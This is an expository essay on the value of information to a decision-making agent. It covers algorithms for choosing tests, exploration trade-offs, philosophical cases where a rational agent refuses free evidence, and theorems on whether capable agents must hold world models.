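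Valuing tests one at a time works well for the faults, but it fails in another of their cases, a larger version of the matching coins. Suppose a prize lies in one of 1,024 drawers, each numbered with ten binary digits. There is also a covered coin, and a gauge for each digit that shows whether that digit of the right drawer's number matches the coin. An agent can find the drawer in 11 tests by looking at the coin and reading all the gauges. But neither the coin nor any single gauge makes one drawer more likely than another, so each is worth 0 on its own. Opening a drawer is worth a little, because it raises the chance of naming the right one from 1 in 1,024 to 2 in 1,024. A myopic agent therefore opens one drawer after another, and needs about 512 tests on average.

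### Grouping hypotheses by the action they call for

Golovin and colleagues proposed an algorithm that handles both cases. In the simplest version, each hypothesis determines the result of every test. The algorithm has five steps:

1. Find the best action under each hypothesis, and put hypotheses with the same best action in one group.
2. Draw a line, called an *edge*, between every two hypotheses that are in different groups, and give it a weight equal to the product of their probabilities. Draw no edges within a group.
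3. For each test, work out the total weight of the edges it can be expected to cut. A result cuts an edge if it rules out the hypothesis at either end.
4. Run the test that cuts the most weight for its cost, and remove the edges it cuts.
5. Repeat from step 3 until no edges are left. All the remaining hypotheses are then in one group, so take the action that is best for that group.

In the fault example, all 99 edges lead to the motor fault. Testing for that fault cuts all 99 whatever the result, while any other test cuts about two on average, so the algorithm correctly tests for the motor fault first. In the drawer example, it uses the coin and the gauges because each rules out half of the remaining hypotheses.

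| Rule for choosing the next test | Tests needed for the faults | Tests needed for the drawers |
|---|---|---|
| Most bits about all the hypotheses | about 50 | 11 |
| Highest value on its own | 1 | about 512 |
| Most weight of edges cut | 1 | 11 |

The two-coin example shows why the algorithm works when valuing each look separately doesn't. The groups are "match" (two heads or two tails) and "no match" (one of each), with four edges between them. Looking at one coin cuts three of the four edges, so the algorithm counts this as progress even though the look has no value by itself.

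The algorithm never runs a test merely to tell apart the last few hypotheses in a group, but irrelevant differences can still lead it to run useless tests earlier. Suppose a third coin, which has nothing to do with the bet, also lies on the table. There are now eight hypotheses and 16 edges. Looking at any one of the three coins cuts 12 of the edges, so the algorithm may well start with the irrelevant one. An agent does better if it can leave such details out of its hypotheses.

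Real tests are often noisy, so they make hypotheses less likely without ruling them out. *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (2016) points out that an agent may then be unable to cut every edge even if it runs every test. Golovin and colleagues addressed this by instead grouping the possible full sets of test results according to the action the agent would choose after seeing them all. The agent stops when no further results could change its choice. This rule is stricter than the one in the formula for $W(b)$, under which an agent also stops when a change is possible but too unlikely to justify more tests.

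They tried a faster approximation of the algorithm on a problem from economics, working out which of four theories best describes how a person chooses between gambles. Each test offered a choice of two lotteries. On simulated people whose choices were partly random, the approximation identified the right theory more accurately than counting bits did. Valuing each test on its own did worse than picking tests at random. But when the simulated people also varied in how strongly they disliked risks and losses, counting bits did slightly better than the approximation. The researchers then gave 30 tests to each of 11 real people. The simplest theory, that people maximise the average payoff, best described most of them.

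### When more than one action would do

Often several actions would work under the same hypothesis. For example, a robot can press a button from many starting positions. If its designers assign each possible button location to only one group, the robot will run tests to choose between actions that would both succeed.

In *Near Optimal Bayesian Active Learning for Decision Making*, Javdani, Chen and colleagues (2014) therefore let the groups overlap. A *decision region* is the set of all hypotheses under which a particular action would succeed. The agent runs tests until all the remaining hypotheses lie inside one region, a task they call *decision region determination*. The agent doesn't need to know which hypothesis is true, or even which of the suitable actions is best.

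Edges between pairs of hypotheses are not enough for this task. Suppose that action A succeeds under hypotheses 1 and 2, action B under 2 and 3, and action C under 1 and 3. Each pair of hypotheses shares an action that works, so there would be no edges to cut, but no action works under all three. Javdani and colleagues therefore use edges that join $k$ hypotheses at once, where $k$ needs to be at most one more than the largest number of regions any hypothesis belongs to. In this example $k$ is 3, and a single edge joins all three hypotheses. Once a test rules out any one of them, the agent can act.

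One test of the method used a database of 1,682 films. A simulated user had a target film and, when shown two others, picked the one more similar to it. The program had to find a category that contained the target film. With eight overlapping categories, it needed 6.7 questions on average. A version that put each film in only one category needed 8, and evaluating questions one at a time needed 10.3.

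The researchers also simulated a robot hand that had to find a button by touch. In this task, evaluating tests one at a time did about as well as the new method, perhaps, they suggest, because two or three touches were usually enough. Myopic choice may therefore be good enough for a short investigation, although it can fail even with two tests, as in the coin example.

### How good are the guarantees?

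Golovin and colleagues also proved that the expected cost of their algorithm's tests is at most $2\ln(1/p_{\min}) + 1$ times that of the best possible plan, where $p_{\min}$ is the probability of the least likely hypothesis. With 1,000 equally likely hypotheses and no overlapping regions, this factor is about 15. Javdani and colleagues gave a similar guarantee for overlapping regions, with $k$ in place of the 2.

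Both guarantees relied on a general theorem about greedy choice whose proof was wrong. *Comments on the proof of adaptive submodular function minimization* (Nan and Saligrama, 2017) identified the faulty step using an example with five hypotheses and three tests. *Minimum Cost Adaptive Submodular Cover* (Al-Thani, Cui and Nagarajan, 2022) later proved a version of the theorem that makes the factor four times as large, or about 59 for the same 1,000 hypotheses.

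The general theorem is false in its original form. *Lower Bound on the Greedy Approximation Ratio for Adaptive Submodular Cover* (Harris and Nagarajan, 2024) describes a case with four tests in which the theorem implies that greedy choice is optimal. The agent needs one positive result and has three cheap tests and an expensive one that is certain to be positive. Two of the cheap tests check separate things, and the third overlaps with both. All three look equally good at the start, so a greedy agent may begin with the overlapping test, which makes its expected cost about 15% higher than necessary. A computer search found a case where the excess is 30%.

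A guarantee of at most 59 times the lowest possible cost is weak when tests are expensive. The algorithms do far better in the examples above, but no efficient method can guarantee much better in every case. Golovin and colleagues cite a proof that it is computationally intractable to get within a factor of the lowest cost that grows more slowly than the logarithm of the number of hypotheses.

### Experiments that use up reward

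In all these examples, the agent tests before it acts. But often the only way to learn about an option is to choose it and give up the reward another option would have given.

Suppose a known option pays 0.6 a turn. An untried option pays 0.9 a turn with probability 0.3 and otherwise 0.2, and one trial reveals which. The trial itself has an expected payoff of 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41, which is 0.19 less than the known option pays. Afterwards the agent can choose the better option every turn, and can expect 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.69, a gain of 0.09 a turn. If $n$ turns remain, trying the new option changes the agent's expected total by

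$$-0.19 + 0.09\,(n-1).$$

The net gain from trying the new option is −0.01 with three turns left and 0.08 with four, so the agent should try it only if it has at least four turns left.

The same formula shows why an agent should explore early. If the agent has 20 turns, it can expect to gain 1.52 by trying the new option on the first turn but only 0.62 by waiting until the eleventh, because the loss from the trial is the same but fewer turns remain to use the result. Waiting makes sense only if something will change in the meantime, for instance if the agent will soon see someone else try the option.

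An experiment can also take an agent away from its goal. *On the Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoff* describes a simulated agent in a small maze that starts between two possible goals. One gives a reward of 1 and the other a penalty of 10, so a blind guess is worth −4.5 on average. A sign two steps in the opposite direction shows which is which. The best policy is to walk to the sign and back, and the only benefit of the first two steps is information. In another simulation, the agent gets only an imprecise reading of its position, but it gets a new one wherever it goes, so it can walk towards the goal and learn on the way. So how much an agent has to give up to explore depends on its surroundings.

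Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *Learning to Optimize via Information-Directed Sampling*, propose a rule for such problems that doesn't require planning many turns ahead. *Regret* is how much less an option pays than the best option would have paid. At each turn, the agent chooses so as to minimise

$$\frac{(\text{expected regret this turn})^2}{\text{bits learned about which option is best}}.$$

The denominator counts only information about which option is best, so it excludes facts that don't affect the choice. In the example, the known option has an expected regret of 0.09 and provides no information. The untried option has an expected regret of 0.28 and provides 0.88 bits. The rule lets the agent choose between them at random, and the ratio is lowest if the agent picks the untried option with a probability of about 47% each turn until it has tried it once.

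Russo and Van Roy prove an upper limit on total expected regret that depends on how uncertain the agent initially is about which option is best. They also report very good results in simulations of standard problems. But the rule doesn't account for how many turns are left, so an agent following it might try the new option on its last turn, when it could no longer use what it learned.

### Why the best policy can end in a permanent mistake

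The economist Michael Rothschild proved in 1974 that an agent following an optimal policy can settle permanently on the worse of two options. His example was a shop that doesn't know how many customers would buy at each of two prices. The shop experiments for a while and eventually keeps to one price, and there is some chance that it's the wrong one. Two identical shops could end up charging different prices for good.

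A noisy version of the last example shows how this happens. Suppose the untried option is a machine that pays either 1 or nothing on each turn. There is a 30% chance that the machine is good and pays out on 90% of turns. Otherwise it is bad and pays out on 20%. The game has a 10% chance of ending after each turn, so the agent can expect nine more turns after the present one.

The machine is worth trying once. If it pays nothing, the probability that it is good falls to about 5%, and another try would earn the agent about 0.36 less on average than the known option. Even if that try showed for certain whether the machine is good, the agent would expect to gain only about 0.05 × 0.3 × 9, or 0.14, from knowing. So it goes back to the known option and stays there. But a good machine pays nothing on its first turn one time in ten, so the agent permanently abandons at least a tenth of good machines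 after a single try. It never discovers the mistake, because using the known option gives it no evidence about the machine.

The agent can leave such a mistake uncorrected without having miscalculated. To be sure of correcting every one, it would have to keep returning to options that look bad, and it expects this to lose more than it gains. (A later section covers reasons to experiment at random anyway.) So an agent that seeks knowledge only as a means to its goal may stop investigating while it is still wrong about something that matters to that goal.

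### The costs of thinking and of wider senses

Working out which test to run also takes time. In Javdani and colleagues' film experiment with 12 categories, the computation took 0.026 seconds when each film belonged to one category and nearly two minutes when each belonged to four. The slower version needed about one fewer question. Two minutes of computing may be worthwhile to avoid a medical test, but probably not to avoid a question that somebody could answer in five seconds.

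An agent has to rely on rough estimates of how much a calculation is worth, because working out the exact value of every calculation beforehand would take still more calculation. *On the Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoff* mentions a planner, developed by the roboticist Nicholas Roy and a student, that first estimates how much perfect information would be worth. If it would be worth very little, the planner ignores future observations, which makes planning much faster. Otherwise it uses the slower method of planning for what it might observe.

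A new sensor, like the one in the third line of Arbital's list, is like an experiment that the agent pays for once and then runs many times. In the umbrella example, the forecast was worth 0.6 on one morning, so a barometer that gave equally good forecasts every day for a year would be worth up to 219. The agent has to count both the price of the sensor and the work of processing its readings, including those that turn out to be useless.

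Adding sensors usually brings diminishing returns. *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2012) shows that when sensors measuring the temperature around a building have independent errors, each new sensor adds no more information than it would have added earlier. An agent can then place the sensors well by choosing one location at a time. This method may fail when readings are informative only in combination, as with the two coins.

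### Questions to a person as experiments

An agent that works for somebody may be unsure what that person wants. It can then treat asking the person a question as an experiment, with the answer as its result. Like other experiments, asking uses resources, in this case the person's time and attention.

A question that would be very informative in principle may be too hard to answer. According to *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2020), earlier robots tended to ask whatever they were most uncertain about, without considering whether the person could easily answer. If a robot shows somebody two almost identical movements and asks which is better, the reply may be little more than a guess. The paper's method chooses questions where the robot is unsure of the answer but the person is not, and it determines when further questions are redundant or no longer worth the effort.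 In simulations and a user study, it produced easier questions and learned people's preferences faster.

*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah et al., 2020) considers when an agent should ask a person what they want. Many systems learn a person's preferences in one phase and act on them in another, so they have to ask their questions before they know which answers they will need. The paper compares them with an assistant that treats asking and acting as parts of a single decision problem. In one example, a robot fetches an apple that may have worms in it. If there are worms, the robot needs to know whether the person wants bad apples in the bin or on the compost heap. The assistant looks at the apple first and asks only if it finds worms, because otherwise the answer would not change what it does.

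In another example, the robot is baking a pie for someone who is busy elsewhere, and it doesn't know which filling she would like. Every pie needs dough, so it makes the dough first and asks about the filling when she is available. If she were about to leave for the day, it might do better to ask right away, even about things it would probably never need to know.

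## When would a rational agent refuse free evidence?

The proof that free evidence never has a negative value is valid, so an agent can have reason to refuse such evidence only if one of the assumptions behind the proof fails. There are four:

1. Looking changes nothing else. The state of the world, the value of each action and the behaviour of other agents stay as they were, and the fact that the agent looked is not evidence about any of them.
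2. The possible results divide the possibilities cleanly. Whatever the world is like, exactly one of them is true, and the agent learns that one.
3. The agent has a single probability for each hypothesis and maximises expected utility.
4. The agent will update by Bayes' rule and then take the best action, and it is certain of this beforehand.

(The calculation also covers only the hypotheses the agent has thought of, which is a further limit that a later section discusses.)

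### When other agents know about it

Savage argued that an agent can always ignore what it has seen, but other agents may not believe that it will. Wheeler illustrates this with a game devised by the economist Martin Osborne, which we can adapt to the paperclip-maker's hill.

Suppose the richest ore is equally likely to be on the north or south side of the hill. The paperclip-maker can dig on either side, or in the middle, where there is some ore either way. Before the paperclip-maker digs, a haulage company has to decide whether to build a road to the hill. The road would double what the paperclip-maker gets from any successful mine, but the company profits only if the mine is in the middle. In each cell, the company's payoff comes first.

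| | Mine in the middle | Mine on the rich side | Mine on the poor side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company builds the road | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Company doesn't build | 1, 1 | 1, 1.5 | 1, 0 |

If the paperclip-maker doesn't know which side is rich, digging on one side gives it an average of 1.5 with the road and 0.75 without. Digging in the middle gives it 2 with the road and 1 without, so it digs there. The company can work this out, so it builds the road and both get 2. If a free survey tells the paperclip-maker which side is rich, and the company knows this, the rich side becomes the better place to dig with or without the road. The company expects the paperclip-maker to dig there and doesn't build, so the paperclip-maker should refuse the survey because it would get 1.5 instead of 2.

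The survey hurts the paperclip-maker only because the company knows about it. If the paperclip-maker could run it without the company suspecting, the company would build the road and the paperclip-maker would get 3. But a company that knows a secret survey is possible and free will assume that the paperclip-maker has run one. The paperclip-maker is then better off if the company can see that it is unable to find out, or if it can sign a binding contract to dig in the middle.

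Wheeler's other example is the economist George Akerlof's account of used cars. A dealer knows which cars are bad, and customers know that the dealer knows, so they won't pay the price of a good car for any car. A warranty can solve this problem, and so could making the dealer as ignorant as the customers.

*Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) points out that Blackwell's theorem is about a single agent in a game against nature, and may not hold in games with several players. One could defend the theorem by arguing that the survey isn't free if the company reacts to it, but then an agent can't tell whether evidence is free until it has predicted how everyone else will respond.

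### When looking affects the payoffs or is itself a clue

*Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* begins with someone choosing between a crime novel and a biography, who prefers the novel because he enjoys the suspense. If he read a plot summary first, he would learn who the villain is and would rather read the biography, so he refuses the summary. The usual reply is that the summary isn't free. Ye, in *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making*, counts evidence as free only if neither gathering it nor its content affects the value of any outcome. By that definition, a test drill that floods the mine isn't free either.

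*Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes a stranger case, in which an agent may take either a black box or a white box, and may first look out of the window to see whether it is raining. A reliable predictor has already filled the boxes. If she predicted that the agent would look, she put $1 in the black box. Otherwise she put $2 in the white box. The agent thinks the two predictions equally likely. If it doesn't look, it will take the white box, which is worth $1 on average by its present probabilities. If it looks, it will conclude that the predictor expected this and take the black box, which is worth only $0.50 by those same probabilities. Looking gives the agent evidence about the boxes, even though the weather has nothing to do with them. So it should not look.

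The main theories of rational choice disagree about whether to accept free evidence in a variant of *Newcomb's problem*. A clear box contains $1,000. An opaque box contains $1,000,000 if a reliable predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if she expected it to take both. *Evidential decision theory* judges an action by how well things probably go for an agent that takes it, and recommends taking only the opaque box. In the variant, the agent may look inside the opaque box first. Whatever it sees, it will then want the extra $1,000 and take both boxes. The predictor foresees this, so agents that look nearly always find the box empty. Evidential decision theory therefore recommends not looking. *Causal decision theory*, which counts only what an action would bring about, recommends taking both boxes whether or not the agent looks, so looking does the agent no harm.

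Pettigrew describes a theorem by the philosopher Michael Nielsen that generalises this contrast. It concerns theories that value an action using the agent's probabilities on the supposition that it takes that action. Of these, only a particular type of causal decision theory always favours free evidence. But the theorem leaves out anything that the act of looking might reveal, and the case of the two boxes shows that a causal decision theorist can still have reason not to look. Similar situations arise in ordinary life, since people who expect an inspection prepare for it, though nobody has met a predictor as reliable as the one in that case.

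### When possible results overlap

Pettigrew also gives an example in which an agent should refuse evidence even though it is true and getting it doesn't change the facts. A man's handkerchief is equally likely to be rose, teal or ochre. If it is rose or teal, he will say "rose or teal". If it is ochre, he will say "teal or ochre". An agent can bet that the handkerchief is teal, winning 3 units if it is and losing 2 if not. Without asking, the agent declines, because betting has an expected loss of a third of a unit. If it asks and takes the answer at face value, it will think teal is 50% likely whichever answer it hears, so it will bet. By its present probabilities, asking therefore has an expected loss of a third of a unit.

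The problem arises because both answers leave teal possible. An agent that knows the man's habits can solve it by concluding that the handkerchief is ochre when he says "teal or ochre", because he would have said something else if it were teal. It then bets only after hearing "rose or teal", and asking is worth a third of a unit. Pettigrew reports a proof by Miriam Schoenfield that the best way to update in general is, like this agent, to treat the fact that one received certain evidence as what one has learned, rather than the evidence alone.

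Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, use an example from the philosopher Timothy Williamson to argue that an agent can't always do this. In Ye's smaller version, an unmarked clock has one hand, which is equally likely to point in any of four directions, numbered 1 to 4. A glance from a distance rules out only the direction opposite the hand. The agent can bet on "odd" or "even" for 60 cents, and a winning bet pays $1. Without looking, it buys neither bet. If the hand is at 1, a glance leaves 4, 1 and 2. Two of these are even, so the agent becomes two-thirds confident of "even" and buys the losing bet. The same happens at every position, so an agent that looks is certain to lose 60 cents.

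In this example, the agent can't tell exactly which directions the glance has ruled out. If it knew that 4, 1 and 2 were left, it could work out that the hand is at 1, because a glance leaves those three only when the hand is there. But for all it knows, the hand is at 2 and its evidence is that the hand is at 1, 2 or 3.

Some philosophers reply that one can always tell what one's evidence is. Ahmed and Salow answer that this is controversial, and that a principle as obvious as "look before you leap" was never supposed to depend on it. Another objection is that a glance should make the agent most confident of the true position. An agent that gave 80% to the true position and 10% to each neighbour would buy the winning bet. Ahmed and Salow agree, but show that if each neighbour gets more than 25%, looking is still harmful at some price for the bets. The example is much less of a problem for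 an agent that can keep an exact record of what its sensors registered, since it can then reason as in the handkerchief case.

Several researchers have looked for weaker conditions under which free evidence still never hurts. According to Pettigrew, John Geanakoplos showed in 1989 that three conditions are enough: the evidence is always true, an agent that learns something also learns that it has learned it, and any two things it might learn either exclude each other or one implies the other. Kevin Dorst and colleagues found in 2021 that an agent should accept free evidence before every possible decision exactly when it trusts its later estimates. This means that if it found out that it will later expect some quantity to be at least a given amount, it would now expect at least that amount. The agent in the clock example fails this condition. If it found out that it will later expect the "even"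 bet to pay at least 60 cents, it could infer that the hand is at an odd number and the bet will pay nothing.

Evidence that fails these conditions can still help with some decisions. On a clock with twelve positions, a glance is useful for a bet on which half of the dial the hand is in. Pettigrew gives another example based on work by Nilanjan Das, who studied inquiries in which an agent knows beforehand that it will become more confident of some claim whatever it learns. An investigator suspects that one of three executives, including the chief executive, committed fraud, and she can question an assistant who is loyal to the chief executive. The assistant will name the culprit if it is one of the other two, but will falsely name one of them if it is the chief executive. If nobody could prosecute the chief executive anyway, the investigator should question the assistant, even if she will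 believe his answer. She may do better not to question him if a false accusation would do great harm.

### Agents that dislike risk

The next exceptions arise when agents don't maximise expected utility. Suppose an agent must choose between two bets on a die.

| Bet | Die shows 1 | Die shows 2 or 3 | Die shows 4, 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Bold | −1 | 4 | 0 |

The philosopher Lara Buchak defends a rule that allows an agent to give extra weight to bad outcomes. The agent starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a function of the probability of doing at least that well. In this example from Ye, the function is the square of the probability. The cautious bet scores $0 + (1/2)^2 \times 1 + (1/6)^2 \times 1$, or about 0.28. The bold bet scores $-1 + (5/6)^2 \times 1 + (1/3)^2 \times 4$, or about 0.14, so the agent prefers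 the cautious bet.

Suppose somebody offers to tell the agent whether the die shows 3 or less. If it does, the cautious bet scores 1.11 and the bold bet 1.22, so the agent will switch to the bold bet. If it doesn't, both bets pay nothing. Accepting the offer therefore has the same consequences as choosing the bold bet now. The agent prefers the cautious bet, so it should refuse. An agent that maximised expected utility would choose the bold bet with or without the information.

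Buchak's rule breaks the *independence axiom*, which implies that a preference between two bets shouldn't depend on outcomes they share. Ye credits Peter Wakker with the general explanation of why breaking this axiom can lead agents to refuse free evidence. If an agent prefers one bet now, but would prefer the other after learning that the shared outcomes won't happen, it has a reason to avoid learning this.

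Wakker and the philosopher R. A. Briggs regard this as a serious drawback of such rules. One argument for their view is that a cunning bookmaker could charge the agent to withhold the information. Ahmed and Salow set out several replies, without endorsing them. One is that no such bookmakers exist. Another is that the appeal of free evidence is not a neutral reason to accept the axiom, because evidence can mislead, and on a theory that allows for caution, the likely benefit may not always outweigh that risk. Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019), in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence*, go further, arguing that if Buchak's kind of caution is rational, avoiding evidence can even be commendable from the standpoint of forming good beliefs.

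There are reasons to take the cautious rules seriously. Many people prefer a certain £1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of £1 million, a 10% chance of £5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. They also prefer a 10% chance of £5 million to an 11% chance of £1 million. Nobody who maximises expected utility can have both preferences, but few people think it foolish to have both. Expected utility theory also has odd consequences. Ahmed and Salow cite a result about an expected utility maximiser who values each extra dollar less than the last. If he would always refuse an even chance of winning $110 or losing $100, he must also refuse an even chance of winning any sum, however large, or losing $1,000.

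### Agents without exact probabilities

An agent may also feel unable to put a single number on its uncertainty. Wheeler gives the example of someone who will say only that Germany's chance of winning the next World Cup is between 10% and 90%. Suppose somebody also tosses a fair coin. The result is a match if Germany wins and the coin lands heads, or if Germany loses and the coin lands tails. Whatever Germany's chance is, the probability of a match is 50%.

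The agent can bet on a match, winning €1 if there is one and losing €1 if not, or it can pay €0.50 to avoid betting. The bet has an expected value of zero, so the agent takes it. But suppose it sees the coin first. If the coin lands heads, there is a match only if Germany wins, which has a probability anywhere from 10% to 90%. If it lands tails, there is a match only if Germany loses, and the range is the same. Statisticians call this widening of the probability from 50% to a range *dilation*. An agent that judges options by their worst expected value within the range will now rate the bet at −€0.80 and pay the €0.50 instead. If it knows this in advance, it will prefer not to see the coin.

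This can't happen to an agent that settles on a single probability. If it gave Germany a 90% chance, it would bet after heads and pay the €0.50 after tails, and seeing the coin would be worth €0.15 to it. But many people's choices don't fit any single probability. Pettigrew describes an urn with 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. People tend to prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, which suggests they think red is more likely. Yet they prefer a bet on "black or yellow" to a bet on "red or yellow", which suggests they think black is more likely.

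Grünwald and Halpern argue in *When Ignorance is Bliss* that an agent with a set of probabilities is sometimes better off ignoring even relevant information. Bradley and Steele take a middle position in *Can free evidence be bad?* (2016). They find it irrational to pay to avoid free evidence but reasonable to have imprecise beliefs, and they show that the plausible rules for choosing with such beliefs don't guarantee that free evidence is worth taking. They favour rules that merely permit an agent to avoid free evidence over rules that require the agent to avoid it. So, like Wakker and Briggs, they treat refusing free evidence as a reason to doubt the choice rule.

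### Agents that expect to misuse what they learn

An agent that maximises expected utility and has precise probabilities may still doubt that it will reason correctly later. Suppose there is a chance $m$ that the woman with the umbrella will muddle the forecast, leaving the umbrella at home when it predicts rain and taking it when it predicts dry weather. Her expected utility from looking is $8.6 - 2.2m$. She can get 8 by taking the umbrella without looking, so she should avoid the forecast if $m$ is more than about 27%.

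In *Rational Aversion to Information*, Neth argues that an agent which is uncertain whether it will update by Bayes' rule can be rationally required to refuse free, relevant evidence. He also thinks there are good reasons for this uncertainty. His argument drops only one assumption of the standard theory, that the agent is certain how it will reason in the future.

The woman can avoid the problem if somebody else can act on the forecast for her. She could ask a housemate to listen to it and put the umbrella in her bag only if it predicts rain. Whether she carries the umbrella would then depend on the forecast, although she might never hear the forecast herself.

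### Making the act depend on the answer

Ahmed and Salow base their replacement for Good's theorem on this idea. They propose that a rational agent will make its action depend on the true answer to any question whenever it can do so freely. With the forecast, the woman can choose among four plans: always take the umbrella, never take it, take it only if the forecast is for rain, or take it only if the forecast is for dry weather. Without the forecast, she has only the first two. The best of the four can't be worse than the best of those two, by any standard that ranks plans consistently.

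Their principle doesn't depend on the independence axiom or require the agent to learn anything. The risk-averse agent can follow it by planning to take the cautious bet whatever the die shows. By its present standards, the agent does worse only if it looks at the evidence and then makes a new choice.

Ye thinks the principle is too weak. An agent that acts straight away also makes its action depend on the answer to a question, even if it is a trivial one, such as how a two-headed coin will land. The principle therefore never requires an agent to gather evidence. She proposes instead that an agent should prefer more informative free evidence, in Blackwell's sense, if the agent is certain that it will carry out the plan that looked best beforehand. This applies even to the clock, because an agent that responds to the right reading 80% of the time can plan to bet against whatever a glance suggests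 and will gain 20 cents on average.

But such an agent has to be *resolute*, meaning it sticks to its plan even if it later prefers to do something else. The agent at the clock would have to buy a bet that it then thinks will probably lose. Some decision theorists think a rational agent does this, because otherwise it predictably does worse by its own earlier standards. Others think it should choose by its present preferences at each point, and allow for this when deciding whether to look. Ye doesn't take a side, and her principle applies only to resolute agents.

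### Which exceptions matter among other agents?

Both players in the haulage game are rational in the standard sense. They maximise expected utility, have precise probabilities and reason perfectly, so better reasoning would not help the paperclip-maker. The claim that capable agents will tend to gather relevant evidence therefore needs to be qualified for cases where others can observe or predict what they learn. In many of these cases, an agent still has reason to want the knowledge if it can get it secretly. It has reason to remain ignorant mainly when others would otherwise assume that it knows.

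The fear of misusing evidence doesn't depend on a disputed theory either, but it should matter less to an agent that reasons reliably or can entrust the decision to a mechanism that follows its plan. Risk-averse agents and agents with imprecise probabilities are exceptions only if their ways of choosing are rational and they don't stick to their plans. These exceptions would not apply to the expected-utility maximisers that Omohundro expects advanced AI systems to become. The clock example depends on whether an agent can always tell what its evidence is, which is disputed.

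## Must a capable agent have an accurate model of the world?

An agent that gathers evidence has to store what it learns, but not necessarily as a picture of the world. The woman with the umbrella could forget what she learned about the weather and remember only to take the umbrella today. According to Arbital's list, an agent should have an accurate model wherever an error would hinder it. Several researchers have tried to prove something stronger, that an agent can't be highly capable without an accurate *world-model*, meaning whatever in the agent lets it predict what will follow from its actions.

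The roboticist Rodney Brooks took the opposite view in his 1991 paper "Intelligence without representation". *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) summarises him as holding that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can emerge in agents that sense and react without any explicit representation of their surroundings.

### The good regulator theorem

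In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed to have proved that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be *isomorphic* with the system it regulates, meaning that the two have the same structure. A regulator is anything that keeps some outcome steady, as a thermostat does with room temperature.

*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) explains that the proof establishes much less. The proof assumes that the regulator knows the exact state of the system, and that the state and the regulator's action together determine the outcome. It counts a regulator as successful if the outcome is as predictable as possible, measured in bits of uncertainty. If a regulator sometimes responds to the same state with actions that lead to different outcomes, it could make the outcome more predictable by always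 producing whichever of those outcomes is already more common overall. So the best regulators produce a single outcome for each state, and the simplest of them also take a single action in each state. Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system because its action depends only on the system's state.

The neighbour who always carries an umbrella meets this definition, because she stays dry in all weather and always responds to a given kind of weather in the same way. By Conant and Ashby's standard she is a model of the weather, even though she may not know whether it is raining. Richens and colleagues also object that a regulator which takes the same action in every state would count as a model.

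A reader's comment on *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* gives a worse case. Suppose a city's streets tend to fill with rubbish, and a regulator can fight this but won't always succeed. The streets are most predictable if it does nothing, so doing nothing counts as "good" regulation. Another reader replied that by "good" Conant and Ashby meant only good at keeping things regular. That defence is fair, but it leaves the theorem with little bearing on agents that prefer some outcomes to others.

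*A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* proves a version of the theorem for a regulator with imperfect knowledge of its environment. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A “Good Regulator Theorem” for Embodied Agents*, point out that artificial life researchers have built many systems that perform tasks with apparently no model. They take this to suggest that the original theorem doesn't generalise easily, and develop the intuition behind it in a different way.

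### Storing information before knowing what it is for

Wentworth's repair replaces predictability with expected utility and lets the regulator work from imperfect evidence. Among the best regulators, the simplest behave as if they first worked out their probabilities and then acted only on those. But a rule that goes directly from evidence to action could produce the same behaviour, so the behaviour doesn't show that a regulator has a model.

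To close this gap, he has the evidence arrive in two rounds. The agent sees some data, stores part of it, and only later learns which decision it faces, which he calls the "game". Storage takes resources, so the agent keeps as little as it can while still making the best decision every time.

Suppose the woman hears the forecast in the evening and can leave herself only a short note for the morning. If her only decision is whether to take an umbrella, the note needs just one bit, because all that matters is whether the chance of rain is above 20%. But she may instead have to decide whether to hang out the washing, which is worthwhile only if the chance is below 10%, or whether to have a picnic, which is worthwhile only below 40%. The note then has to distinguish four ranges. If she could face any of a great many decisions, any two probabilities would call for different choices in at least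 one of them. For example, if a decision depended on whether the chance was above 62%, a note that read the same for 61% and 63% would lead her to choose wrongly in one of the two cases. So she has to record the probability itself. She leaves out everything else about the forecast, because it would take up space and could never change what she does.

Wentworth proves that, in general, the information an agent stores must match its probabilities exactly, though the agent can encode it in any way. The agent doesn't yet know which game it will play, so it must keep everything that could matter in any possible game.

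The proof depends mainly on the condition that, for any two different states of belief, there is at least one possible game in which the best play differs. One reader compares the set-up to training a neural network, where the training data are the first round, the network's weights are the stored information, and new images to classify are the second round. Another doubts that real training data are varied enough to meet the condition exactly, and expects a network to store whatever has affected its performance so far. The proof also requires perfect decisions and minimal storage. An agent with plenty of memory could keep a recording of the forecast and work out the probability only when it needed it.

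### What an outsider can learn from an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind dropped the requirement of perfect decisions. Their environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always knows which one it is in. If the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, the environment moves to state $s'$ with a fixed *transition probability*, written $P_{ss'}(a)$. There are at least two actions, and the agent can eventually reach any state from any other. The agent is a policy that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action, with no randomness.

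The simplest goals are to reach a certain state now, at the next step or eventually. A longer goal is a sequence of these sub-goals in a fixed order, and the number of sub-goals is its *depth*, $n$. A goal can also include alternatives. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

No real agent achieves every goal as often as the best policy would, so the theorem allows a *failure rate*, $\delta$. For every goal up to depth $n$, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best policy's chance. If the best policy would achieve a goal 50% of the time, an agent with $\delta = 0.1$ must achieve it at least 45% of the time.

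The theorem states that anyone who can put goals to such an agent and see its choices can calculate an estimate $\hat P_{ss'}(a)$ of every transition probability, with an error of at most

$$\left|\hat P_{ss'}(a) - P_{ss'}(a)\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2\,P_{ss'}(a)\,\big(1-P_{ss'}(a)\big)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

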